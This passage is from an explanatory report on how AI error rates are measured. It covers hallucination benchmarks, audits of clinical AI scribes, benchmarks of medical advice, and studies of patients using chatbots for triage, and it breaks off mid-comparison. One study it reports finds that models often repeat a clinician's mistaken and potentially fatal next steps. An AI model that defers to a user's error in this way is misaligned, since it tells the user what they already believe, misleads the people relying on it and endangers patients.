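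The early evidence on OpenAI's newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, is mostly anecdotal. *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, reports that developers who tried the model in its first hours complained that it was unstable, communicated badly and hallucinated more. The same article puts it second on Artificial Analysis's general intelligence index, so a model can apparently improve on capability tests while users find it less reliable.

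### Tests built from ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's own tests use material closer to everyday chat. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August, describes three sets of prompts. The first represents real, fact-heavy conversations. The second contains conversations where users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. The third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A language model with web access checks the answers, and OpenAI reports both the share of claims that are wrong and the share of answers with at least one wrong claim. In its description of the tests, OpenAI does not specify whether the tested models could search too.

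GPT-5.6 Sol, the version for Plus and Pro subscribers, made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors than the previous default model on all three question sets. GPT-5.6 Luna, apparently the version for free users, cut errors by more than 60 percent on the high-stakes questions but only by about 30 percent on the other two sets. If Luna is the free version, free users got about half as much improvement on ordinary factual questions as subscribers did.

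These are relative improvements. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates "do not reflect production prevalence" (how common errors are in actual use) because it chose prompts on which models are likely to fail. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning for a test that uses only the flagged conversations. The test counts answers that contain any error and answers that repeat the error the user had flagged. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

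*GPT-6 Astra Review*, a post on a personal blog, reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2 to 4.2 percent. Its author reads the second figure as the share of answers that are confident and wrong. If it is instead the share of claims that are wrong, most long answers would contain an error. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy say that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. The article also quotes a disclaimer in OpenAI's announcement that scores are "the maximum at any effort", so a user on a fast default setting may see weaker results.

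Automated judges also make mistakes, which matter more as models improve. If 1 percent of a model's claims are wrong and the judge catches them all but also rejects 1 in 200 correct claims, the measured error rate is about 1.5 percent, and about a third of the claims counted as errors are actually correct. A judge that relies on the web may also accept a false claim that many websites repeat.

### From claims to answers

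The error rate for GPT-5.2, an older model that OpenAI introduced in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* in December 2025, depends heavily on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%, new data shows* gives both rates for the Thinking version, based on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. An AI model with web access judged 0.8 percent of claims to be wrong and found at least one major error in 5.8 percent of answers.

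As with the 40-claim answer in the previous section, the risk of an error grows with every claim. If each of n claims has a probability p of being false, and the claims are independent, then

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a plan for a weekend in an unfamiliar city makes 25 claims about opening hours, ticket prices, train times and so on, and p is 0.8 percent. The chance that all 25 are right is 0.992²⁵, or about 82 percent, so the plan has about an 18 percent chance of containing an error, more than twenty times the rate per claim. A traveller who books everything in the plan faces that 18 percent risk, but one who only wants to know when the museum opens faces a risk of 0.8 percent.

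Treating errors as independent is only an approximation, because they tend to come in groups. A model with little training data on a small town is likely to be wrong about several things there. One mistake can also lead to others, since each new word depends on the text so far. If the model puts a museum in the wrong district, it may then recommend the wrong bus and a café nowhere near the museum.

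With 100 such plans there are 2,500 claims, of which 20 are false. Those errors could affect 20 plans if each is in a different plan, or only four if they come in groups of five. The formula assumes that errors are independent, which gives about 18 affected plans, close to the maximum of 20. It will therefore usually overstate how many answers contain an error and understate how many false claims each faulty answer contains.

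The published rates for GPT-5.2 loosely fit this picture. If errors were independent, error rates of 0.8 percent of claims and 5.8 percent of answers would imply about seven claims per answer, which seems low for a model that writes at length. Clustered errors would explain the low figure, as would a mix of short and long answers or a stricter standard for what counts as a major error.

### Why the same model can have very different error rates

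*GPT-5.2* (2025), a blog post about the model's release, cites a Mashable report that GPT-5.2 Thinking has a hallucination rate of 10.9 percent, and a lower rate with web browsing. The 5.8 percent above is therefore probably the rate with browsing on. Search also seems to change which model looks better. GPT-5.1 had a lower rate than GPT-5 in the Mashable figures (12.7 against 16.8 percent) but a higher one in the AIgazine figures (8.8 against 7.3 percent).

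| Model | Unit counted | Web search | Prompts | Judge | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Answers | Off | Hard factual questions | Reference answers | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Answers | Off | Hard factual questions | Reference answers | About 12% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Answers | Probably off | Modelled on ChatGPT use | AI model with web access | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Answers | Probably on | Modelled on ChatGPT use | AI model with web access | 5.8% |
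| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Claims | Probably on | Modelled on ChatGPT use | AI model with web access | 0.8% |

The tests in the table differ in nearly every column, so we can't conclude from it that GPT-5.2 is more reliable than the much newer Fable 5.2. The choice of prompts probably matters most.

Suppose a model gets half of the questions on a hard benchmark wrong, and one in 200 of all other questions. If 1 percent of the questions people ask are as hard as those on the benchmark, the model's error rate in real use is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1 percent. The benchmark error rate is fifty times as high, although both figures are correct. Developers still have a good reason to test on hard questions, because at a 1 percent error rate, 1,000 ordinary questions yield only about ten errors, too few to tell whether a new model is slightly better than the old one.

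The flagged conversations in OpenAI's tests are a more extreme selection, because each was included after an earlier model made an error. Even that model might do better on a second attempt, since some of the original errors were due to chance. The set also leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

Real use can be harder than a benchmark in some ways, because people leave out details, build false assumptions into their questions and hold long conversations. A model's error rate on a hard test is therefore not an upper limit on its error rate in chat.

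### News questions with search

Journalists at public broadcasters have tested AI assistants by asking them about the news, as people do in everyday use. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published the results with the BBC in October 2025. In EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. All four assistants can search the web. Professional journalists evaluated more than 3,000 answers, according to Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust*.

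AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* reports that 45 percent of the assistants' answers about news had at least one significant issue. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, appeared in 31 percent of answers, and major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20 percent.

The 45 percent figure, which got most of the attention, is not a rate of confabulation, because it includes answers that report an event correctly but attribute it to the wrong broadcaster. The 20 percent figure is closer, although a model may give an outdated answer because it read an old article, not because it invented anything. A major inaccuracy in one answer in five is still a poor result for people who want to know what happened, and it shows that access to search does not by itself make answers reliable.

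The rate also varied widely between assistants. Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, which the EBU (2025) attributes largely to poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied about a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35 percent.

The judges were well qualified to spot mistakes about the news, and they came from many countries, so the problems were probably not limited to English. But they worked for organisations that compete with the assistants for readers, and they may have been stricter about attribution than an ordinary reader. A companion toolkit from the BBC/EBU team counts refusing to answer a legitimate news question as a failure, whereas AA-Omniscience has no penalty for refusing. The headline figures have no human baseline, so we can't tell from them how an assistant compares with a hurried reader's own search or a friend's account of the news.

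The assistants already seemed to be improving in 2025. The full BBC/EBU report notes improvements since an earlier study by the BBC alone, but warns against comparing its results, which cover many publishers, directly with those of the earlier study. The EBU does not appear to have repeated the study in 2026. The models behind all four assistants have since changed, so the 2025 percentages are probably out of date and may well be too high.

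The share of people exposed to such errors was still fairly small. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey cited by the EBU, 7 percent of online news consumers used AI assistants to get news, compared with 15 percent among people under 25.

### Why most casual errors do little harm

Most errors in casual chat probably do little harm. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a film, nobody does anything differently. A cook who reads that a cake needs 40 minutes will check it before taking it out. Someone who asks for a politer version of an email knows what the email was about and can delete any promise she didn't intend. Under the scoring rule from the first section, a low threshold suits these uses.

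This is a reasonable argument about the harm from a typical error, but heavy use weakens it. People send ChatGPT alone more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to UNU. If only one message in a million led to a seriously harmful mistake, there would be about 2,500 such mistakes a day, though no one can work out the true proportion from an error rate alone.

People also ask serious questions in the same window as trivial ones. Health is the main personal use in the four countries above, and OpenAI keeps a separate set of medical, legal and financial prompts because users ask about these things. Someone may ask for a chicken recipe and then, a minute later, whether chicken left out of the fridge all night is safe for a toddler. Both questions look casual and both answers are equally fluent, but the user can't safely test the second answer by trying it, as they could with the recipe.

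## What changes when clinicians rely on the output?

A doctor can judge an answer about a toddler and spoiled chicken better than most parents. But her training helps her catch a mistake only if she reads the answer closely and the text contains some sign of the mistake. Much of the evidence from medicine concerns cases where one of these conditions isn't met.

Clinicians use language models to write records, such as chart summaries and consultation notes, and to get advice on care, such as a suggested diagnosis or next test. Researchers can check a consultation note against what people said and did in the room, but to judge advice they have to ask specialists what it should have contained. An error in a note may do no harm until another doctor reads it months later, while wrong advice does harm when someone follows it, and incomplete advice does harm when someone assumes it is complete.

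### How an invented finding enters the chart

An AI scribe transcribes a consultation and drafts a clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to read, correct and sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) put the same consultations through three commercial scribes. In one telephone consultation, the clinician says aloud that they would normally examine the patient at this point but can't. One scribe's note nevertheless includes the patient's description of a rash under physical examination, as if the clinician had seen it.

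This is probably the birthday problem again. Clinical notes usually have an examination section, so text that looks like findings is a likely continuation whether or not anyone examined the patient. Fox and colleagues saw the same pattern wherever the audio left a gap. A patient whose name was inaudible appeared in one note as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand that nobody had mentioned. Another note listed a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible. If that patient were having a heart attack, the entry could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin.

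Once the clinician signs the note, the sentence has a doctor's authority behind it. Later readers seldom have the recording, so they can't check the note against it. Electronic records also make text easy to reuse. A nurse may add the aspirin allergy to the patient's allergy list, a colleague may copy the last note to start the next one, and a referral letter may repeat both. The allergy then appears in several documents written by different people and looks better established than it did at first. The audits of scribes stop at the finished note, so they don't measure how often this happens.

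The main safeguard is the clinician's review, and clinicians differ greatly in how much of a draft they change. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. Of the 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 143 (15 percent) unchanged. Some physicians changed about 2 percent of the words on average and others 69 percent. An unedited note may simply have been a good one, but a range this wide suggests that physicians do not all review drafts equally closely before signing them.

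### How many notes contain errors?

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 450 notes that GPT-4 wrote from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, using 18 different set-ups. Two doctors from a group of 50 checked each note sentence by sentence against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

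| | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (17% of errors) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

An invented sentence was much more likely to be major than an omitted one, as Asgari and colleagues stress, but omissions were so much more common that the notes still had over three times as many major omissions as major inventions. The two error rates don't show this because the invention rate is a share of sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a share of sentences in the far longer transcripts.

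Small changes in method made a large difference. When the model listed the facts in the transcript before writing the note, it produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 4 when it had a structured prompt and skipped that step. The best set-up produced 3 hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or about 0.1 and 2.2 per note, and none of the omissions were major. An earlier study had found an average of 1 error and 4 omissions per note written by a person. The comparison is encouraging but not very secure, because the two studies used different reviewers and Asgari's team refined the prompts, which came from its own product, on the same 25 consultations it used to score them. The study also used GPT-4, which is long out of date.

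The largest of the 2026 audits gives a more worrying figure for commercial products. Fox and colleagues collected 565 notes on 142 consultations, which included recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, American encounters from a public set, and 40 consultations the team wrote itself. An AI model searched the notes and proposed 13,678 errors, of which it rated 5,898 as important. Two models reviewed these with instructions to reject any they defensibly could, and a third settled disagreements. The 618 proposed errors that survived were spread over 177 notes, or 31 percent of the total. Excluding invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might not need to invent, lowers the figure to 25 percent.

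The errors often involved drugs. One note listed half the prescribed dose of paracetamol. Another replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug. The scribe also recorded Cetraben, an emollient, as cetirizine, an antihistamine. In other notes, it recorded an electrocardiogram as done when the practice had not yet arranged it, or left out the diagnosis the doctor had just explained to the patient.

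The 31 percent figure is uncertain because it depends on how strictly the reviewing model was told to judge errors. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of proposed errors the same model confirmed rose from 9 to 79 percent. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the sampled notes contained a failure. Clinicians checked only 33 of the confirmed findings and upheld 32. But they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors, so either the audit misses many real errors or clinicians tend to agree with any flag they are shown. The standard may also explain why only 23 percent of the audit's findings were omissions, compared with 54 to 86 percent of errors in earlier studies with human reviewers.

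The physicians in the pilot described above were far more satisfied. Taylor and colleagues report that they rated 337 of 356 of their own notes, or 95 percent, free of significant errors. The pilot has the advantage over the audit of using real consultations, but physicians could report only the errors they noticed, and they presumably corrected those. The errors that reach the chart are mostly the ones they missed. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an outpatient trial in which 47 percent of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including drugs and allergies that nobody had discussed. A fifth of that group called them frequent.

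Buyers may give these risks little weight, as happened in Ontario. The Auditor General of Ontario (2026) examined how the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, approved 20 AI scribes. Each vendor produced notes from the same two simulated recordings. Nine of the 20 products invented content, such as "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had mentioned masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. These figures count products rather than notes, and two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate. Vendors also ran the recordings offline, so they could have tried several times and submitted the best result.

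All 20 products passed because the accuracy of the notes made up only 4 percent of the total score, while a business presence in Ontario made up 30 percent. The evaluation did not set a minimum score for accuracy, as NIST's profile suggests doing. Supply Ontario told the Auditor General that it would introduce minimum thresholds for future AI purchases but disagreed that accuracy needed more weight. Doctors did not have to confirm in the software that they had reviewed each note, and Supply Ontario agreed to look into requiring this.

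Notes were not necessarily better before AI scribes. Doctors forget things and write notes late in the day, and one vendor's comparison, cited by Fox and colleagues, found hallucinations in 20 percent of physicians' notes and 31 percent of its AI notes on the same encounters. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a larger comparison, in which blinded raters scored notes from 11 scribes and 18 people. The scribes' notes were consistently worse, especially for thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Such rating scales are not very reliable, though. When raters scored 220 emergency department notes twice on the scale that this study adapted, the two sets of scores hardly correlated.

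### Advice that leaves something out

The most thorough test of advice on care is NOHARM, a benchmark that Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues introduced in *First, do NOHARM* (2025) and expanded in 2026. It is built from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a specialist answers a primary care doctor's written question using the patient's chart, without seeing the patient. The benchmark has 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. To protect patients, physicians changed details that did not affect the medical question. Specialists then chose ten alterations to each case that should not change the right advice, such as an extra item in the medical history, which added 1,000 variants.

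Each system's advice was scored against a list of actions a doctor might take in each case. Eight language models proposed 17,278 actions, which physicians merged into 4,249. Three board-certified physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission. A rating of 1 or 9 means the error could cause severe harm, but an error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed on it. A language model matched each system's free-text advice to the list, and its matches agreed with those of physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other.

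Wu and colleagues evaluated 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that retrieve information from medical literature and guidelines. The share of cases with at least one potentially severe error ranged from 2.9 to 24.6 percent, depending on the system. A hypothetical doctor who did nothing at all would have made such an error in 37 percent of cases. Every system therefore did better than inaction, but most patients have other alternatives.

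Doing nothing can't include recommending a harmful drug, so all its errors are omissions, and its 37 percent rate is roughly the share of cases in which leaving something out could count as severe. Compared with that share, a rate of 24.6 percent is worse than it sounds, and even 2.9 percent is about one in 13 of the cases where a severe omission was possible.

More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions. The benchmark's main score shows how badly an answer can do without a single false sentence. It combines precision, the share of a system's recommendations that experts rated appropriate, with recall, the share of the appropriate actions that the system recommended:

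F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Mild, moderate and severe items have weights of 1, 8 and 24. Suppose a patient needs one action whose omission could cause severe harm, two whose omission could cause moderate harm and four mild ones. The weights add up to 24 + 16 + 4 = 44. An answer that includes everything except the critical action has perfect precision, so a fact-checker would find nothing to correct, but its recall is 20/44, or 45 percent, and its F1 score is 0.63.

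Some severe errors of commission are not confabulations either. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised stopping the next dose and involving her oncologist and an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised going ahead slowly with other drugs to dampen the reaction. That advice is dangerous, but a model could give it without inventing any facts.

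The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, with no significant differences among them, and their scores fell less than those of the general models when irrelevant details changed. This advantage may come partly from better instructions as well as from retrieval. A prompt asking for complete advice improved the general models but made the clinical tools slightly worse, which Wu and colleagues attribute to instructions that the vendors had probably built in already. Having a second model review a draft worked better than having the first model review its own, by 2.6 percentage points on average, although the strength of the final reviewer mattered more.

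The study followed no patients, so these rates do not measure harm to them. Wu and colleagues warn that the rates are indicators for this set of cases, not rates of real clinical events. The cases were puzzling ones from outpatient care, chosen partly for their clinical significance. The grading model was strict and often counted an action as missing when the advice only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might well provide without a reminder. At least one doctor, who may know better, sees an incomplete answer before it can injure a patient, and often a specialist, a pharmacist or a second appointment provides another chance to catch the problem.

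### What a count of false statements misses

If most of the potential for severe harm comes from what an answer leaves out, a confabulation rate is a poor proxy for it. Training a model to say less when it is unsure can reduce false statements while increasing the potential for severe harm, because some of what the model omits will be advice that a patient needed.

The scoring rule from the first section assumes that abstaining costs nothing. That is reasonable for a quiz but not for a missed heart attack. Suppose that a right recommendation earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L and silence costs S. If a recommendation has a probability p of being right, making it is better than staying silent when

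p − (1 − p) × L > −S, or p > (L − S)/(1 + L)

With L = 9 and S = 0, the model should answer only when it is at least 90 percent sure, as before. If silence loses 5 points (S = 5), the threshold falls to 40 percent. A threshold that low might be justified for recommending an urgent blood test, because the test is cheap and missing the disease could cause serious harm. The threshold for recommending a risky drug would be much higher, so no single threshold suits a whole consultation.

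An open "I don't know" is less harmful than an unflagged omission, because the doctor at least learns that she should look elsewhere. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks just like a complete one to a doctor who trusts the system.

Measuring hallucination alone is still useful, mainly for comparing models. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) tested 11 models on seven tasks. The median general-purpose model gave answers free of hallucination 77 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for models specialised in medicine. Those specialised models had extra training on medical text, whereas the clinical tools that did best in NOHARM look things up. A medical label is therefore a poor guide to a product's reliability.

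Asking a model to reason step by step reduced hallucinations in 86 percent of the comparisons and raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 88 to over 97 percent. Physicians who examined the remaining hallucinations traced 64 to 72 percent of them to faulty reasoning about causes or timing rather than missing knowledge, so giving the model more documents might not have prevented those errors. However, the benchmark does not closely resemble clinical work. In some tasks, the model must give an article's title from its database number, and the link between the two is almost arbitrary.

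Physicians looking for hallucinations also flag omissions, not just false statements. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o had to put the events of a difficult case in order, and physicians marked up its answer. One of them objected that the answer never mentioned the patient's gastric bypass six years earlier, which was central to the diagnosis. This omission was recorded as a kind of hallucination.

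Kim and colleagues also surveyed 70 clinicians, of whom 92 percent had encountered medical hallucinations and 85 percent considered them capable of harming patients. The sample is very small, and some respondents probably skipped these questions, since neither percentage matches a whole number of people out of 70. The answers show that clinicians have encountered the problem, but not how often it occurs or whether they have seen it harm patients.

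### Physicians with an assistant

Wu and colleagues also tested what physicians do with the advice. They recruited 101 practising generalists in the United States, mostly from internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote management plans for six of the NOHARM cases. For two cases, the physicians could search the internet and use reference works but not AI. For another two, they had a chat window with GPT-5.4. For the remaining two, they could use any resource, including commercial clinical tools. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, in varying order, differences in skill between physicians should largely cancel out.

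The physicians scored higher with access to AI than without it. The gain was modest, and assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. One reason is that some of them never used the assistant. The others exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and sending more messages was not associated with a better plan.

The other reason is that, in many conversations, physicians left appropriate actions that GPT-5.4 had suggested out of their plans. The physicians also thought of appropriate actions that the model had missed. Wu's team calculated that if each physician had added everything the model recommended, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4 as the physicians used it.

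This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, which researchers usually study by planting errors in the advice. It also matters for estimating harm, because clinicians, like the model, can leave things out, so even a complete answer may not reach the patient in full.

These results don't show that doctors should copy down every suggestion. Complete plans score higher, and a physician writing about an invented patient for a study has little reason to list every routine step. Some of the missing actions might have happened in a real clinic anyway. Adding every suggestion also gives the patient more tests and appointments, and the raters were told to ignore cost and the burden on the health system. Only trials in working clinics can show whether patients end up better off.

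### When the clinician is wrong first

So far we have considered errors that the model makes and the clinician has to check. In practice, clinicians often give their own opinion before asking for the model's. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how this affects the models' recommendations, using 61 published case records from the New England Journal of Medicine and 21 configurations of eight models. Each model first worked on the case alone, then was given it again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis.

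When the list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis, the models named that diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often on average. Some of this increase surely came from copying the list. When the list left out the correct diagnosis, the models named it 5.4 points less often on average, but GPT-4o dropped almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting didn't drop at all.

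The misleading lists also contained next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, which clinicians had graded by the harm each could do. Models often repeated these steps. GPT-4o repeated those that could lead to death 78 percent of the time, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort 26 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro 11 percent. More capable models seem more resistant, and newer ones have since appeared, but even 11 percent is uncomfortably high for potentially fatal advice.

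These tests used a simulated clinician and difficult cases that a journal had selected for teaching, so the percentages will not carry over to an ordinary clinic. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because a doctor who asks for a second opinion and gets her own mistake back will probably feel more certain of it. She also cannot tell from the answer where the idea came from.

Two remedies looked promising. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32 to 5 percent. The filter could also remove correct but unusual suggestions, so it may reduce wrong suggestions but add omissions. A simpler remedy was to have clinicians say they were unsure. In the three models tested, this restored the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input.

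A clinician is unlikely to express doubt about what she reads in a signed note. If a scribe invented an examination in last month's note and she pastes that note into an advice tool, the tool receives the false finding as an established fact. Lopez's team tested mistaken opinions rather than mistaken records, but a recorded examination gives even less reason for doubt than a colleague's guess.

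## What changes when patients ask a chatbot about their health?

When a patient asks about her symptoms, the chatbot works from her description. She may leave out the most important detail because she doesn't know it matters, whereas a doctor would have asked about it. She usually can't tell whether the reply is right, and at home nobody else reads it before she acts on it. If the reply sounds reassuring, she may wait several days before seeking care.

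Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk (2025) describe an extreme case in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Too much bromide can cause paranoia and hallucinations, and his blood bromide level was more than 200 times the upper limit of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital.

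His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not establish what answer he had received from ChatGPT. They thought from the timing that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the response included bromide and a note that context mattered. It contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know, which a pharmacist would have asked. The answer the man received may not have been a confabulation, since bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning.

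### How many people ask

One case doesn't show how often this happens, but very many people ask chatbots about their health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5 percent of all ChatGPT messages are about health care. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about it in a given week, and over 40 million people do so every day. Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) puts the weekly figure at more than 230 million people when wellness is included. More than half of users ask ChatGPT to check or explore symptoms, according to Gizmodo's *More Than 40 Million People Use ChatGPT Daily for Healthcare Advice*.

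OpenAI published these figures in the month it launched a health product, so it had some reason to define health broadly. Independent polls also find wide use, though. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, reported in June that 29 percent of American adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17 percent two years earlier. SSRS's *KFF Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* describes a KFF survey of 1,343 adults from February and March, in which 29 percent had asked AI tools about their physical health in the past year and 16 percent about their mental health. Health care providers are still a much more common source of health information. PBS's *Why so Americans are using AI for health guidance* cites a Pew survey in which about 85 percent of adults got health information from providers and about 2 in 10 got it from chatbots at least sometimes.

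Many people doubt that they can judge a chatbot's answers. In an earlier KFF poll, 56 percent of adults were not confident that they could tell whether what a chatbot told them was true. Among people who used AI, half said the same.

### The Oxford experiment

The best evidence on whether chatbots help people make better health decisions comes from a randomised experiment led by researchers at Oxford. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios and asked them to respond as if they had fallen ill at home. The conditions ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each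 scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Three groups used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the web before answering). The fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 responses between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

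| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in chats with users | Right level of care, model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named a relevant condition, about 47 percent of the control group would have done so. Fewer than 44.2 percent of the chatbot users chose the right level of care, which did not differ significantly from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

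The table shows where information was lost. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases, but they mentioned one in only about 69 percent of conversations with users, because users often left out symptoms or the model misread the message. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information, though users supplied more later in seven of them. Users then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final lists. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were right. Of the conditions users finally listed, 39 percent were right, so users were hardly better at picking the right suggestion than if they had chosen at random.

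False statements played only a small part in this. One model recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. In the most worrying example, two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A test of the model's medical knowledge could easily miss such a failure. In several cases, models scored over 80 percent on exam questions about the relevant conditions while their users scored below 20 percent on the matching scenarios.

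Simulated patients also could not replace the human participants. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, and its results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people. This is probably because a model given the case description passes on the facts more fully than a person does.

The experiment is limited because its participants weren't ill and earned £2.25 each, so they had little reason to keep asking questions. Real symptoms might make people more careful, or just more frightened. The models tested are also long out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users would do better too. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models.

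Indirect evidence suggests that patients' wording still makes models less accurate. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rewrite 1,000 exam cases in a clinical voice and in two patient voices, one shaped by worries about money and work and the other by family and tradition. Clinical language models were less accurate on the patient versions, even though an automatic check confirmed that every version kept all the facts. The patient versions were about twice as long as the originals, and human raters found them less realistic than the clinical ones, so the effect of real patients' wording may be larger or smaller.

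### Recognising an emergency

Underestimating urgency is the error most likely to delay care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), a study in Nature Medicine, examined this error in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. Over three days that month, the researchers collected 960 answers to 60 case descriptions, each in 16 variants. According to their log, the product ran on GPT-5-mini in thinking mode. It had to answer with one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department now.

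The study became known for finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated 52 percent of emergencies. That figure represents 33 of 64 answers, all about one of two conditions. ChatGPT Health recommended too low a level of care in 28 of 32 answers about a worsening asthma attack and in 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. It made no such mistake in a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Combining the two sets lowers the rate to 17 percent. Both rates depend on which conditions the researchers included, so neither applies to emergencies in general.

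The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health repeatedly treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It had the facts right but misjudged how urgent the case was. Ashwin Ramaswamy, the lead author, told Medical Economics that the product did well in textbook emergencies but struggled when the danger was not immediately obvious.

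In cases where either of two adjacent levels of care was acceptable, the recommended level shifted in 13 percent of answers when the message said that family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3 percent when it didn't. ChatGPT Health also overestimated urgency in 65 percent of answers about problems that patients could safely watch at home, and in 95 percent when the message contained no test results. People who followed such advice would fill waiting rooms unnecessarily.

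Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the 52 percent owes a lot to the test itself. The original prompts forced a choice of letter and told the chatbot not to ask questions first. They put the same 60 cases to GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro in four formats. For the four case descriptions behind the original figure, the results were:

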